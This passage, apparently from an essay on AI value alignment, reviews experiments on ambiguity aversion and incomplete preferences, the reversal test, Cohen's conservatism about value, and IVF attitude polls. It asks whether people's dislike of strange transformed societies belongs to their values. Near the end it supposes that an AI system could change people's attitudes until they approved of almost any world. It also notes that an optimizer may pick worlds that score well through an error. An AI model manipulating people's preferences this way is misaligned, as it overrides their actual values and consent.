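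If dissimilarity makes options hard to compare, this defence becomes stronger, because the present and a society of merged memories are very different. The bias should then be strong between these two and weaker between two strange worlds of the same kind. But the idea about dissimilarity is an untested one about gambles, and applying it to whole societies goes far beyond the evidence for it.

Most of the experiments also concern indecision about how likely outcomes are, whereas silence is indecision about how much one values them. Anyone who learned what was in the bags of chips could rank the gambles. The headset experiments come closer to testing for silence, because subjects could read what each headset offered and still had to weigh unlike features against each other, but the choice of a headset affects very little of a person's life.

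The difference in scale could make people either more or less willing to give up their society than students were to give up a gamble. A student who keeps a gamble for a few minutes has had no time to become attached to it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expect the bias to be stronger in real life, where people have lived with their choices, defended them to others and formed habits around them. People may also be attached to their society partly because they love particular things in it, which a laboratory gamble can't reproduce. But many students gave up their gambles for a small advantage, and a strange world might offer enormous advantages.

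We couldn't infer why people are reluctant to move to a transformed society from how reluctant they are. Loss aversion predicts strong resistance because the move would mean losing nearly everything familiar. Inertia also predicts strong resistance, because admissible scorings may disagree widely about such a society. An AI system that learned a complete ranking from people's choices would rank the present higher, though people may have stayed with the present only because they had no ranking of the two.

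Better evidence of a real preference would come from people who can't stay where they are. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small town in West Germany that had to move because it stood on a lignite deposit. The government offered to rebuild it nearby, and planners proposed scores of layouts. The townspeople chose one very much like the winding, unplanned streets they were leaving. Samuelson and Zeckhauser call this status quo bias, but inertia in Bewley's sense doesn't explain it, because every layout meant moving to a new town. The residents seem to have ranked the plans partly by how closely they resembled home. This is only an anecdote about street plans, and the residents may just have found the familiar layout easier to judge, but it comes closer to showing a preference for the familiar than any of the experiments with gambles do.

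## Whether ambiguity aversion extends to unfamiliar worlds

The townspeople in West Germany could see on paper what each new layout would be like. People considering a transformed society know far less about it, and they may reject it just because they don't know what they would get. Ambiguity aversion is economists' term for preferring bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. If this attitude extends to unfamiliar worlds, people rank those worlds low because so much about them is uncertain, and premise 3 of the gap argument is wrong.

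### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg made ambiguity aversion famous in 1961 with thought experiments about urns. One urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You bet on a colour and draw one ball at random. Suppose every winning bet pays $90, so that a bet's average winnings in dollars equal the number of winning balls.

| Bet | Balls that win | Fewest winning balls if between 20 and 40 are black |
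|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 30 |
| Black | 0 to 60 | 20 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 50 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 60 |

Given the first two bets, most people choose red over black. Given the last two, most choose "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Each choice seems reasonable, but no single estimate of the number of black balls, b, supports both. Someone who prefers red, which wins on 30 balls, must expect b to be less than 30. "Black or yellow" wins on 60 balls, while "red or yellow" wins on 30 red balls and 60 − b yellow ones, or 90 − b in total. Someone who prefers "black or yellow" must therefore expect b to be more than 30.

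In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that allows both choices. A person has a set of probability distributions, Π, and judges each bet by its worst expected value over the set:

value of x = the minimum of E_π(u(x)) over every π in Π.

Suppose she thinks that between 20 and 40 of the balls are black. The last column of the table gives each bet's value under this rule. She prefers red to black by 30 to 20, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" by 60 to 50. The rule is called maxmin because she picks the bet with the highest minimum value.

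Maxmin gives every bet a single number, so it can compare any two bets. Bewley's unanimity rule, applied to the same beliefs, doesn't rank red against black, because black is worth $20 at one end of the range and $40 at the other. The same uncertainty can therefore produce aversion or silence, depending on which rule a person follows. If an experimenter makes her choose, she might bet on red under either rule.

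### How common the aversion is

Ambiguity aversion seems mild on average and seems to vary widely between people. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed an earlier experiment in which 154 subjects repeatedly divided a budget among three securities. Each security paid out in one of three possible states. One state had a known probability of one third, and the other two had unknown probabilities that added to two thirds. A subject could avoid all ambiguity by buying equal amounts of the two securities that paid out in the states with unknown probabilities.

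The researchers fitted a more flexible version of maxmin, which gives a weight of α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best. Pure maxmin has an α of 1, and an α of one half amounts to ignoring ambiguity. The best-fitting values were mostly just above one half. In Ellsberg's urn, with 20 to 40 black balls, someone with an α of 0.55 would value the black bet at $29 and the red bet at $30. Raising the prize on black from $90 to $95 would make her switch to black, if she cares only about her winnings.

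The sample also split almost evenly. This model better explained the choices of 42.9% of subjects, while the choices of 44.8% were better explained by assuming that they treated the three states as equally likely. Dembo and colleagues warn against using any one model for everybody.

Most experiments have used moderate chances of winning something, as Ellsberg did. To see whether the results extend to losses and unlikely events, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, assigned 501 people to seven kinds of bet. Each person chose a colour, then chose between a bag whose contents they knew and one whose contents neither they nor the experimenters knew. The bags held chips of up to two colours in the groups with even odds and up to ten in the groups with long odds. A second task measured what known chance each person considered as good as the unknown one.

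| Bet | Chose unknown odds | Known chance judged equivalent (median) | Chose unknown odds, leaving out people who seemed neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 38.9% | 48% | 15.4% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 47.9% | 53% | 64.7% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 57.7% | 12% | 71.4% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63.0% | 9% | 28.0% |

Ambiguity aversion appeared in the first row, as usual. But between 63% and 78% of people in these four groups gave answers consistent with having no attitude to ambiguity. The rest avoided unknown odds for likely gains and unlikely losses, and sought them for unlikely gains and likely losses. That pattern comes from only 17 to 26 people per group. In the unlikely-loss row, it is also the opposite of the whole group's choices, since most people in the group preferred the unknown odds.

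Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann argue in *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (published in 2018) that people are averse to ambiguity when gains are moderately likely, but not in general.

Such experiments may hide some of the aversion because researchers often pay subjects for one randomly chosen decision. *Randomize at your own Risk* explains how this can remove the ambiguity. Suppose a subject bets on black in one decision and against black in another, and a coin toss decides which one counts. Her chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, so she has no reason to avoid unknown odds. The bets cancel the ambiguity for her only if she thinks of the decisions together, and some people apparently don't. Kocher and colleagues used random payment, though their first task involved just one choice between bags.

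### A small chance of an enormous good

The exceptions matter because a proposal to transform the world may offer a small chance of something extremely good. Suppose somebody puts that chance at about 1% but can't defend the figure. If people disliked ambiguity in general, they would value this less than a known 1% chance. The results for unlikely gains suggest that many would value it slightly more, since people valued an unknown chance of about 10% as much as a known chance of 12%.

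One reason is that an unknown chance of about 1% could turn out much better than it looks, but not much worse. Pure maxmin gives no weight to the better possibilities. If a person thinks the bag may contain no chips of her colour, a bet on that colour is worth nothing under maxmin.

Bets that mixed gains and losses gave a similar result. When the bag with known odds gave a 10% chance of winning €10 and a 90% chance of losing €10, 67.1% of people chose the bag with unknown odds. Someone who hopes for a utopia but expects a disaster is in roughly this position, so vagueness about the odds might encourage her to gamble. When the known odds made winning and losing €10 equally likely, only 34.2% chose the unknown odds, although the second task didn't confirm this aversion.

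These bets are poor models of choices about civilization. The stakes were small and the long odds were only one in ten, so people may react differently to a one-in-a-million chance of paradise. Both options were also gambles, whereas a person who compares the present with a strange world is usually comparing something she knows well with a gamble. She may refuse the gamble because she dislikes risk, even if she knows the odds well. Still, ambiguity aversion gives the reply to the gap argument the least support when a proposed world could be extremely valuable, which is when a reply is most needed.

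### Comparison, competence and other people's knowledge

How people respond to ambiguity also depends on what they compare a bet with. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky proposed in 1995 that people are averse to ambiguity because they contrast a bet whose odds they know with one whose odds they don't. In their studies, people preferred the bet with known odds when they considered both, but the difference seemed to disappear when each person considered only one. Arló-Costa and Helzner (2010), in *Ambiguity aversion*, object that Fox and Tversky analyse urns with three colours differently from urns with two. They report an experiment in support of a single account in which people have imprecise probabilities.

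If Fox and Tversky are right, we should expect people to be averse to a strange world when they compare it with the present, but not when they compare it with an equally strange one. Someone who had no familiar world to compare it with might feel no aversion. This pattern would be easier to explain if the aversion came from feeling ignorant by comparison than if it came from a judgement about how good the world is.

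Chip Heath and Tversky had found earlier that people often prefer to bet on their own vague judgement when they feel competent in a subject, and prefer games of chance when they don't. A person who has spent years thinking about ideal societies may be drawn to an uncertain utopia that her neighbour avoids, even if they agree about how strange it is, because she feels more competent to judge it.

Suspicion may be another cause. In a typical experiment someone else knows what is in the urn, and it is sensible to avoid betting against someone who knows more. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, removed this imbalance but kept the odds unknown, and found that subjects then preferred the ambiguous bet. Suspicion can't be the whole explanation, because Kocher and colleagues found some aversion to a bag whose contents the experimenters didn't know either.

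But the imbalance in knowledge would be very large if an advanced AI system proposed a new society to people who understood that society far less well than the system did. They would have good reason to hesitate about trusting the system. Letting people they trust examine the proposal might therefore do more to change their minds than making the society more familiar.

Curiosity can reverse ambiguity aversion. According to the theory in *Information gaps for risk and ambiguity*, uncertainty draws a person's attention to questions she can't answer. She tends to avoid a gamble if those questions are unpleasant to think about, and may seek it out if she enjoys thinking about them. Wondering what it would be like to share a neighbour's memories might frighten one person and delight another, so on this theory the uncertainty alone doesn't determine whether someone is averse to the shared-memory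 society.

### Aversion or no ranking

Even when people avoid unknown odds, they may not be ranking the options. Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl designed an experiment to test this, in which people could leave a choice to a random device. In an early version, reported in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (2015), 55 people in Maastricht worked through a list of 21 choices between two urns, each of which paid €15 if the person's chosen colour came up. One urn held red and black balls in unknown proportions and stayed the same throughout. The other held 100 red balls in the first row of the list, and five more were replaced with black balls in each later row. In every row, people could choose either urn or tick a statement that they were indifferent, which left the choice to the device.

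For someone who bets on red, an urn with fewer red balls is worse. If she gives the unknown urn a single value, whether from one estimate or from maxmin, she can be indifferent in at most one row, because only one known urn can match that value. If she uses Bewley's rule, she can be undecided in several rows. For example, if she thinks the unknown urn has between 33 and 47 red balls, she can't rank it against known urns with 35, 40 or 45.

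Cettolin and Riedl excluded people who made plainly inferior choices at the ends of the list, which left 35. Of these, 48% ticked the statement more than once, most of them in consecutive rows. A clear majority of the other answers were for the known urn when it had at least 50 red balls, and for the unknown urn when the known one had 40 or fewer. Without the statement as a third option, the researchers might have recorded ordinary, mild ambiguity aversion and missed the undecided people.

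The researchers checked whether the pattern came from carelessness, or from people barely noticing small differences in value. For a new group, they replaced the unknown urn with a guaranteed €7.50, and 90% of that group ticked the statement no more than once. For a third group, they raised the prize on the unknown urn to €20. The person in the example above should then be undecided when the known urn has 45 to 60 red balls, because a bigger prize makes up for worse odds. As predicted, this group ticked the statement at higher numbers of red balls, and about 60% ticked it more than once.

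But some people like to randomize, so *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) included the follow-up about paying for the device. Only about half of the participants who repeatedly used the device behaved in the follow-up as if they had no ranking, so the clear cases are about a quarter of all participants. That is fewer than the original result suggested, but still too many to treat every refusal of unknown odds as dislike.

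In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) tested the same question but considered more rival explanations. They showed 218 students in Toronto pairs of shapes and offered 30 Canadian dollars for a correct bet on which was larger. Students could split their bet. For each bet, they also stated what known chance of winning they considered equally good, and could give a range if they weren't sure. Before the students started, the researchers picked which decision would count for payment.

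Some answers can't come from anyone with a complete ranking who merely likes to hedge. Suppose a student gives a range of 45% to 55% for each shape. If the known chance is 55%, she prefers a coin toss between that chance and a bet on the left shape to the 55% chance alone, and she says the same about the right shape. If she likes hedging, she should also prefer an even mixture of these two coin tosses to the 55% chance. But she can't sensibly prefer the mixture, because one of the shapes must be larger and so it wins exactly 52.5% of the time.

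In 53% of rounds, students answered as if they had a single probability in mind. They gave at least one range in 41% of rounds, and 90% of those rounds didn't fit the usual models with multiple probabilities, including maxmin. Even a much broader class of models with complete rankings failed in 43% of them, or about one round in six overall. The researchers consider this a conservative estimate of how often rankings were incomplete.

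Students also found it harder to rank options that differed in more ways. They could identify the larger of two squares about as often as the larger of two rectangles with the same areas (58% and 55% of the time). Half gave exactly 50% for both bets on the squares, a sign of indifference, but only 18% did so for the rectangles, where 54% gave at least one range. Societies differ in far more ways than rectangles, so if the effect carries over, people should be undecided more often when comparing societies than when comparing shapes. But these students were unsure about facts, not about what they wanted, which was the money.

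### From unknown odds to unclear worth

Ellsberg's urn is evidence that people rank strange worlds low only if a strange world is like a bet with unknown odds. The analogy works well when people don't know what would happen in that world. If nobody knows whether merged memories would cause mental illness, a cautious person might assume a high rate of illness and stay away. She already ranks health above illness and lacks only the odds.

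The appeal to ambiguity aversion works much less well when people know the facts about an outcome but not how good it is, and premise 3 is about this kind of indecision. Suppose reliable studies show that people with merged memories are healthy, are never lonely, and have no private thoughts. A person may understand all of this and still not know whether such a life is better than hers.

One could extend maxmin to such cases by replacing the several probability distributions with the person's several admissible utility functions, and judging each world by the lowest score any of them gives it. In the earlier example, the present scored 5 on both functions, while the world of pleasure scored 16 on one and 4 on the other. The rule favours the present because its lowest score is 5, while the world of pleasure's is 4.

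But the result depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Probabilities have a fixed scale because they must add up to one, whereas we can triple every score on a utility function without changing its rankings. If we triple the second function, the present scores 5 and 15, and the world of pleasure scores 16 and 12. The world of pleasure now has the higher minimum, although each function still ranks the two worlds as before. To apply the rule, a person would need some way to compare the functions, and her settled rankings may not provide one. So even someone who always assumes the worst about an urn may have no worst case in mind for a world whose facts she knows.

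A defender of the analogy could answer that people are really uncertain about their own future reactions. A person doesn't know, for example, whether she would come to love or hate shared memories. The unclear value of the world then becomes a matter of unknown odds, and caution makes sense again. But this assumes that her later reaction determines how good the world is. Someone who thinks that merging memories might change her values, as living through 300 years of change would, may not accept her later reaction as the standard.

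Economists have tested something closer to unclear worth by studying people who are unsure of their own tastes. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) ran online experiments in which over 1,300 people compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 for a verb and $14 for any other word. People could say that they preferred one gamble, that they were indifferent, or that they didn't know. Nielsen and Rigotti estimated each person's preferences from their rankings, used the estimate to predict their choice in another question, and paid them according to that predicted choice. This gave people a reason not to guess when they had no preference.

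In the main sample, 39% said at least once that they didn't know, but in only about 7% of their comparisons. Uncertainty about the odds made little difference. Of the people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported at least one missing ranking, compared with 36% of those who were sure. The proportion stayed the same when the researchers told people the exact odds. The researchers conclude that the main cause was uncertainty about taste, in this case how much risk people were willing to accept.

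Cettolin and Riedl found that hardly anyone was repeatedly undecided between a known gamble and a certain sum. Their result seems to conflict with Nielsen and Rigotti's because the two studies used different measures. Cettolin and Riedl looked for people who were undecided in several similar rows, whereas Nielsen and Rigotti counted anyone with even one missing ranking. Both results fit the view that unclear tastes are common but affect few simple choices.

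Halevy and colleagues also criticize the payment method, which doesn't guarantee that people do best by answering truthfully. Under this method, people can't report that they would prefer a random mixture of two gambles to either one alone, so some may have answered "don't know" instead.

When Nielsen and Rigotti made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the proportion of people who reported at least one missing ranking rose from 39% to 76%. The change made both the odds and the gambles harder to understand, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of unclear worth. But it counts against the idea that people respond to difficulty by ranking the obscure option low, because many instead say that they can't rank it, at least when the experimenter lets them.

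None of these experiments tests transformed worlds. The prizes were small, known sums of money, and nearly everyone prefers more money to less. To test how people respond to outcomes whose worth is unclear, researchers would have to tell them everything relevant about an unfamiliar kind of life, check that they understood it, and let them say that they couldn't rank it. The researchers would also need to vary how much people knew about that life without changing the life itself. Dislike that faded as people learned more would probably be a response to missing information, while dislike that remained would be evidence of an aversion that the urn experiments can't detect.

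### Do people assume the worst?

One argument in AI alignment is that people are instinctively cautious about uncertain value. On this view, we avoid plans that would put the world into a state whose value we are very unsure of, because we assume such a state is probably bad. We may still look for a safe way to find out more. The emotions responsible, on this view, are fear, caution, hope and curiosity, and most vertebrates may have something similar.

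Ambiguity aversion is a plausible description of everyday prudence. Few people would restructure their town's water supply on a hunch, and an animal in unfamiliar territory tends to explore warily. But a belief that harm is likely can explain this caution without any special aversion to unclear value. Water systems work because many parts fit together, so most arbitrary changes would make them worse. That is a good reason to expect harm from an untested scheme, but it applies less to a plan that careful people have studied and tested. It may still apply to the plans of a powerful optimizer, which tends to find worlds that score well because of an error.

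The experimental results also don't support "assume the worst" if it is taken literally. In Maastricht, the unknown urn could have contained no winning balls, yet most people who picked an urn preferred it to a known urn with 40 winning balls or fewer. Kocher and colleagues' subjects valued an unknown even chance at 48%, and their answers about unlikely gains were slightly optimistic. Most people showed no clear attitude to ambiguity. Any instinct to be pessimistic about unknown odds is weak in the laboratory and sometimes reversed. But the stakes there were low, and people may be much more cautious when a mistake could ruin their lives.

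The argument allows for curiosity, which limits how far it supports the reply. A person who avoids a strange world because she doesn't know how good it is, and would like to find out safely, hasn't ranked that world below the present for being strange. She could begin with a small trial of shared memories among volunteers, study the results, and perhaps extend it. As she learned what such a life was like, she would have less uncertainty to be cautious about. She might then love it, still dislike it, or remain unable to rank it against her own life. Her objection would clearly be to the world, and not to her ignorance of it, only if she still disliked it when she knew exactly what it was.

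## Whether dislike of the strange is part of what people value

Even if someone knows exactly what life with merged memories is like, her dislike of it could come from a mistake. For example, she may favor her present life just because it is the one she has, and may drop her objection once somebody points this out. A completion should respect an aversion that belongs to a person's values and ignore one that comes from an error about them.

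The argument for ignoring dislike of strange worlds has two premises:

1. If a person would give up a dislike on noticing a mistake, that dislike isn't part of her values.
2. Dislike of strange worlds usually depends on such a mistake, because people overrate whatever they are used to.

The argument for respecting it also has two:

1. People have reason to keep valuable things that exist, even if they could replace them with better ones.
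2. Moving to a strange world would destroy or replace many such things.

Both arguments could be partly right, since people can dislike a strange world for more than one reason.

### The reversal tests

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a way to detect the mistake. Suppose someone thinks that increasing some quantity would make things worse. If she thinks decreasing it would also make things worse, she has to explain why the present amount is better than anything slightly above or below it. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. For most quantities, only a few of the many possible values are better than those just above and below them, so it would be a coincidence if the present amount were one of them.

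Lifespan is one of Bostrom and Ord's examples. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the US President's Council on Bioethics raised many worries about using medicine to extend healthy human life. It also said it wouldn't favour reversing some of the past century's gains in lifespan, but denied that the present lifespan is ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both longer and shorter maximum lifespans would be worse than the present one, it should explain why.

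Sometimes there is a good argument for keeping things as they are. Evolution has probably given us hearts of about the right size for our bodies. Making everyone four inches taller would mean redesigning clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit, so a person could reasonably oppose making people either taller or shorter. Uncertainty is a weaker reason to avoid change, because a change may also turn out better than anyone expects. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour.

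The double reversal test deals with the burdens and risks of change by building them into the example. Suppose average intelligence is 100, and a person opposes a safe treatment that would raise it to 105. Then a poison that would lower everyone's score by 5 gets into the water supply. Nobody can remove it, but the treatment would permanently add 5 points and keep the average at 100. Most people would approve of using the treatment. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and the average will rise to 105 unless someone intervenes. Almost nobody would want to add more poison to keep the average at 100.

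But the treatment would also have brought people to 105 if there had never been any poison. Someone who would let intelligence rise in the second case has judged that the result is worth the disruption and the risk, so she needs some other reason to oppose the treatment in the first case.

Both tests work best against resistance to small changes, but a strong optimizer may propose enormous ones. People already share memories by talking and writing. Someone might welcome a little more sharing but think that merging memories every night would be far too much and never talking far too little. She claims only that the best amount lies somewhere between these distant extremes, not that it is the present amount, so her view doesn't depend on a coincidence. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that their test is less conclusive for very large changes for this reason.

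The tests also apply only to quantities that can go up or down, and some features of a strange world may have no obvious opposite. Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognize, and that they overlook one way to meet its burden of proof.

A further limit is that Bostrom and Ord want to correct ethical judgements about consequences and set aside what a person likes. They describe an experiment in which about 90% of students kept whichever gift they had received, a mug or a chocolate bar. They write that keeping the gifts needn't have been irrational if the students had simply become fond of them. Fondness is harder to leave out of a completion of someone's values. A person might fail the reversal test and admit that a smarter society would be better overall, but still love the one she lives in.

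In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen suggests that the inclination to leave things alone probably has some lasting adaptive value. If so, the inclination may be a useful warning of danger, though a careful search for harm could address that warning.

### What earlier people would have thought of us

The other main evidence that people are mistaken to dislike strange worlds comes from history. Karnofsky thinks today's world could easily have sounded like a dystopia to most people even 50 years ago. In *Eutopia is Scary*, the AI alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin into the early 21st century. He writes that Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Yudkowsky expects a good future to shock us in the same way "because it is better".

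This argument assumes that our ancestors' horror would have been a mistake about their own values. Our approval of the modern world can't show that, because our values differ from theirs. Yudkowsky mentions that setting a cat on fire was a popular entertainment in the 16th century, and the people who enjoyed it might have thought us worse for banning it.

The Franklin example is better because Franklin himself ranks our world above his own and is still disgusted by it. If that is possible, disgust at a world is poor evidence that a person's values rank it low. The same doubt applies to Alexander's feeling that worlds which follow a single moral theory are repugnant. But Franklin's reactions are imaginary, and Yudkowsky chose him for being intelligent and forward-looking.

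Yudkowsky doesn't think shock shows that a world is good, either. He writes that the vast majority of possible changes would make things worse, and calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" an annoying non sequitur. Shock is therefore a reason to expect harm, but only until a person knows what the world is like.

### Did people get used to IVF?

In vitro fertilization (IVF), in which an egg is fertilized outside the body, is a common example of opposition that faded with exposure. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. Kiefer writes in *Gallup Brain* that IVF was controversial that year for ideological and health reasons.

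According to Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, revulsion quickly gives way to approval. A 1969 Harris poll found that most Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". A month after Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in 1978, a Gallup poll found that 60% approved of IVF. According to The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR*, 53% of Americans polled that August would have been willing to try IVF if they couldn't have a child.

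The two polls asked different questions nine years apart, so they can't show how many people changed their minds or whether the birth caused the change. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* disputes that the public had to get used to IVF. It says the public was fascinated by IVF and approved of it from the start, and that commentators who expect us to get used to cloning and "designer babies" are rewriting history. An article in The Conversation also says the alarm in the media didn't reflect public opinion.

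Australian polls give a better comparison because they track attitudes to IVF over 20 years. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that support for IVF to help infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. That is a real change, but most Australians already supported it in 1981. Younger people also replaced older ones over those years, so some of the rise may have happened without anyone changing their mind.

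IVF was also unusually easy to get used to, because the method was strange but the result, a healthy child, was a familiar good. The society with merged memories would be strange in its results too. And the technologies people mention in this argument are usually ones that succeeded. A fair test would include proposals that people tried and went on disliking.

### Reasons to keep what exists

G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* gives his three grounds: a thing may matter to people because of their relationship with it, it may matter as the particular thing it is, and people should accept some things as given instead of seeing everything as material to shape. Cohen writes mostly about the value of particular things.

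*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) illustrates the idea with the Book of Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, but eventually gives him ten children and twice as many animals as before. Job still has reason to wish he had kept his first family. If he thought the new children made up for the old ones, he would value the good that children bring and not the children themselves.

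Nebel uses Cohen's principle to answer the reversal test. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence can defend that position without claiming that the present level is best, because either change might damage existing ways of life worth preserving. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, since the benefits of greater intelligence may outweigh this reason for opposing it. Cohen does not say how much weight the reason should have against others, and in *The Truth in Conservatism*, Harry (2007) quotes him asking readers not to expect that of him.

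A completion has to extend what a person already cares about, and Nebel also argues that if we judge a person's preferences only by her other preferences, we can't plausibly condemn status quo bias. People often keep the bias even when they are better informed. People also rarely think it irrational to prefer an outcome because it is better for themselves, even though "me" depends on who is thinking. "Now" similarly depends on when a person is thinking, which weakens the objection that it is arbitrary to prefer something because it exists now.

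Still, something isn't worth keeping just because it exists. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right without any disruption. The genie would reverse the road signs, and drivers would wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would see no reason to stay on the left, because the switch would destroy nothing of value. Cohen's principle doesn't protect injustice or suffering either, however long they have existed.

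Some philosophers think they can explain Cohen's examples without his principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that a thing's history can be part of its value. A perfect copy of an old cathedral would lack the original's history, so someone who only wanted to maximize value could also prefer the original. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) argues that our judgements about Cohen's own cases don't favour his view over standard ones, though it offers another case that does favour his view for people who share his attitude. A completion needn't settle this dispute, because the cathedral ranks above the copy on either explanation.

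*Against Conservatism About Value* makes the more threatening objection that, given how persistent status quo bias is, we would expect people to find Cohen's principle appealing even if it were false. This weakens the evidence for the principle without refuting it. Attachment to particular people is harder to dismiss as bias. Job's grief for his children doesn't look like a mistake he would correct if he learned about the bias. Weijers's respondents were also much more willing to enter an experience machine if their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

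Cohen's reason for keeping valuable things that already exist doesn't depend on whether they or their replacements are strange. It counts against replacing a much-loved market with an ordinary shopping centre, but not against volunteers setting up a society of merged memories on an empty island, provided they destroy nothing valuable in the process. If that society lasted for centuries and developed valuable customs of its own, the same reason would count against making its members return to private minds.

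A Cohen-based reply to the gap argument can therefore explain why people would rank the present above some strange worlds that would replace it, but it doesn't help rank two strange worlds when neither would preserve anything from the present.

### Three checks

One can find out what kind of dislike a person has by checking whether it persists after they learn more about the outcome, become familiar with it and have a different starting point.

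| Check | What to change | What it may mean if the dislike disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell her accurately what the outcome would be like | She was wrong about the facts |
| Familiarity | Let her live with it for a while, with a way back | She got over the novelty, or the experience changed her values |
| Starting point | Ask what she would choose for a stranger who is not yet born, or if she already lived in the other world | She was attached to what she had, or couldn't rank the two |

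A completion should ignore a dislike that disappears with better information. The starting-point check is harder to interpret, because an attachment of the kind Cohen defends will normally fail it. A woman who would grieve if everyone gave up her language would have grieved for a different language if she had grown up speaking it. Her grief isn't a mistake, but it gives her no reason to rank the other language lower for a child not yet born. To distinguish her attachment from mere bias, we can ask what of value the change would destroy. But people can easily invent an answer, and Nebel warns against using the conservative principle as a rationalization.

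Suppose three people opposed IVF in 1978. The first feared that the babies would be unhealthy and changed her mind when she learned that they were well, so her objection fails the information check. The second knew the facts but felt uneasy until a neighbour had a child by IVF, so his objection fails the familiarity check. The third thinks that nobody should create an embryo outside the body. She understands the procedure, has lived with it for decades, and would object just as strongly if she had been born after 1978, so her objection passes all three checks. Some of the 14% of Australians who didn't support IVF in 2001 may have been like her, since they'd had 20 years to get used to it.

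A person might dislike the society of merged memories because she would lose her private thoughts. If members can keep some thoughts to themselves, learning this may satisfy her. But suppose they can't, and she joins a trial for a month, knowing she can leave, and finds the lack of privacy as oppressive as she expected. When asked where a stranger should be born, she chooses a society with private minds, and she says she would want to leave the merged society even if she had grown up in it. That society ranks low in her values, and a completion of them should preserve that ranking.

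But she objects to the loss of privacy, which she already valued in ordinary life. She might accept an equally strange society that kept her thoughts private. If she had disliked the society only because it was strange, her dislike would almost certainly have failed the familiarity check, because a way of life stops being strange once people get used to it. Failing the check doesn't by itself show that such a dislike was a mistake. A person may sincerely value living in a familiar world even though she knows she could get used to a different one.

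### When the dislike would fade after the change

Suppose she dislikes the society now but would love it after a year there. Like the loss-averse lawyer and musician, she would then prefer whichever life she had. Nebel notes that such preferences needn't be inconsistent, because a person never holds both at once. An optimizer would make the change if it relied on her later approval, but not if it relied on her present dislike.

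Her later approval might come from learning something or from becoming a person with different values, and the two can be hard to tell apart. Yudkowsky once tried to invent a better future that would offend him. In it, he abolished science textbooks and made talking about science in public as rude as revealing the end of a film. After a while he began to think that getting rid of textbooks might really be a good idea. He may have discovered something about the pleasure of finding things out, or he may have grown attached to a world he had spent a long time imagining. He seems to have feared the second, since he writes of having to stop that world from sucking out his soul.

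Treating later approval as decisive would also justify too much. Nebel discusses Amartya Sen's example of a "dominated housewife", whose preferences may adapt until she wants the life she is forced to lead. Nebel argues that it may be good for someone to like what she can't change, but that this doesn't make the thing itself good. An AI system that could shape people's attitudes could also make almost any world pass this test by changing the inhabitants until they approved.

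People's present dislike of the strange has no automatic priority either, because their present tastes also came from adapting to their circumstances. Bostrom and Ord point out that children change profoundly as they mature, and nobody thinks growing up is bad for them. A boy's disgust at adult romance is a poor reason to keep him a child. Nebel adds that a disabled person may have projects and relationships that her disability made possible, and may reasonably value her life more than she would have from a very different point of view.

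Whether the woman's values are averse to merged memories therefore depends on which of her attitudes counts. She is averse to them now but prefers them later. If both attitudes count, her values are silent on whether merged memories are better or worse.

She could settle part of this in advance by saying which ways of changing her mind she would trust. She might accept a year in the society with the right to leave, but refuse a drug that would make her content with it. She could not try out an irreversible change to the whole world first, so she would have to decide without knowing whether she would later approve of it because of something she had learned.

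## Completing the ordering in a way that respects the aversion

Someone who can't try out an irreversible change can still decide in advance how an AI system should handle comparisons that her values leave open. If her values don't rank strange worlds against familiar ones, the system can complete the ordering cautiously, using a rule that favours familiar options. If she dislikes strange worlds, each of her admissible utility functions already penalises them, and the system only has to keep that penalty.

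A cautious rule for completing the ordering may lead to the same choice as an aversion that is already part of the person's values. But the rule adds caution that doesn't come from her values, so whoever designs the system has to defend the rule. The aversion needs no such defence, though it protects her only if she has it and it is strong enough.

### How caution leads to maxmin

The maxmin rule judges a bet by its worst average result over a set of probability distributions. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) show in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* that a cautious person whose ordering has gaps will end up following this rule. They describe her by two rankings. The first contains only the comparisons she could justify to other people. It follows Bewley's unanimity rule, so it has gaps. The second is complete and describes what she chooses when she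 has to.

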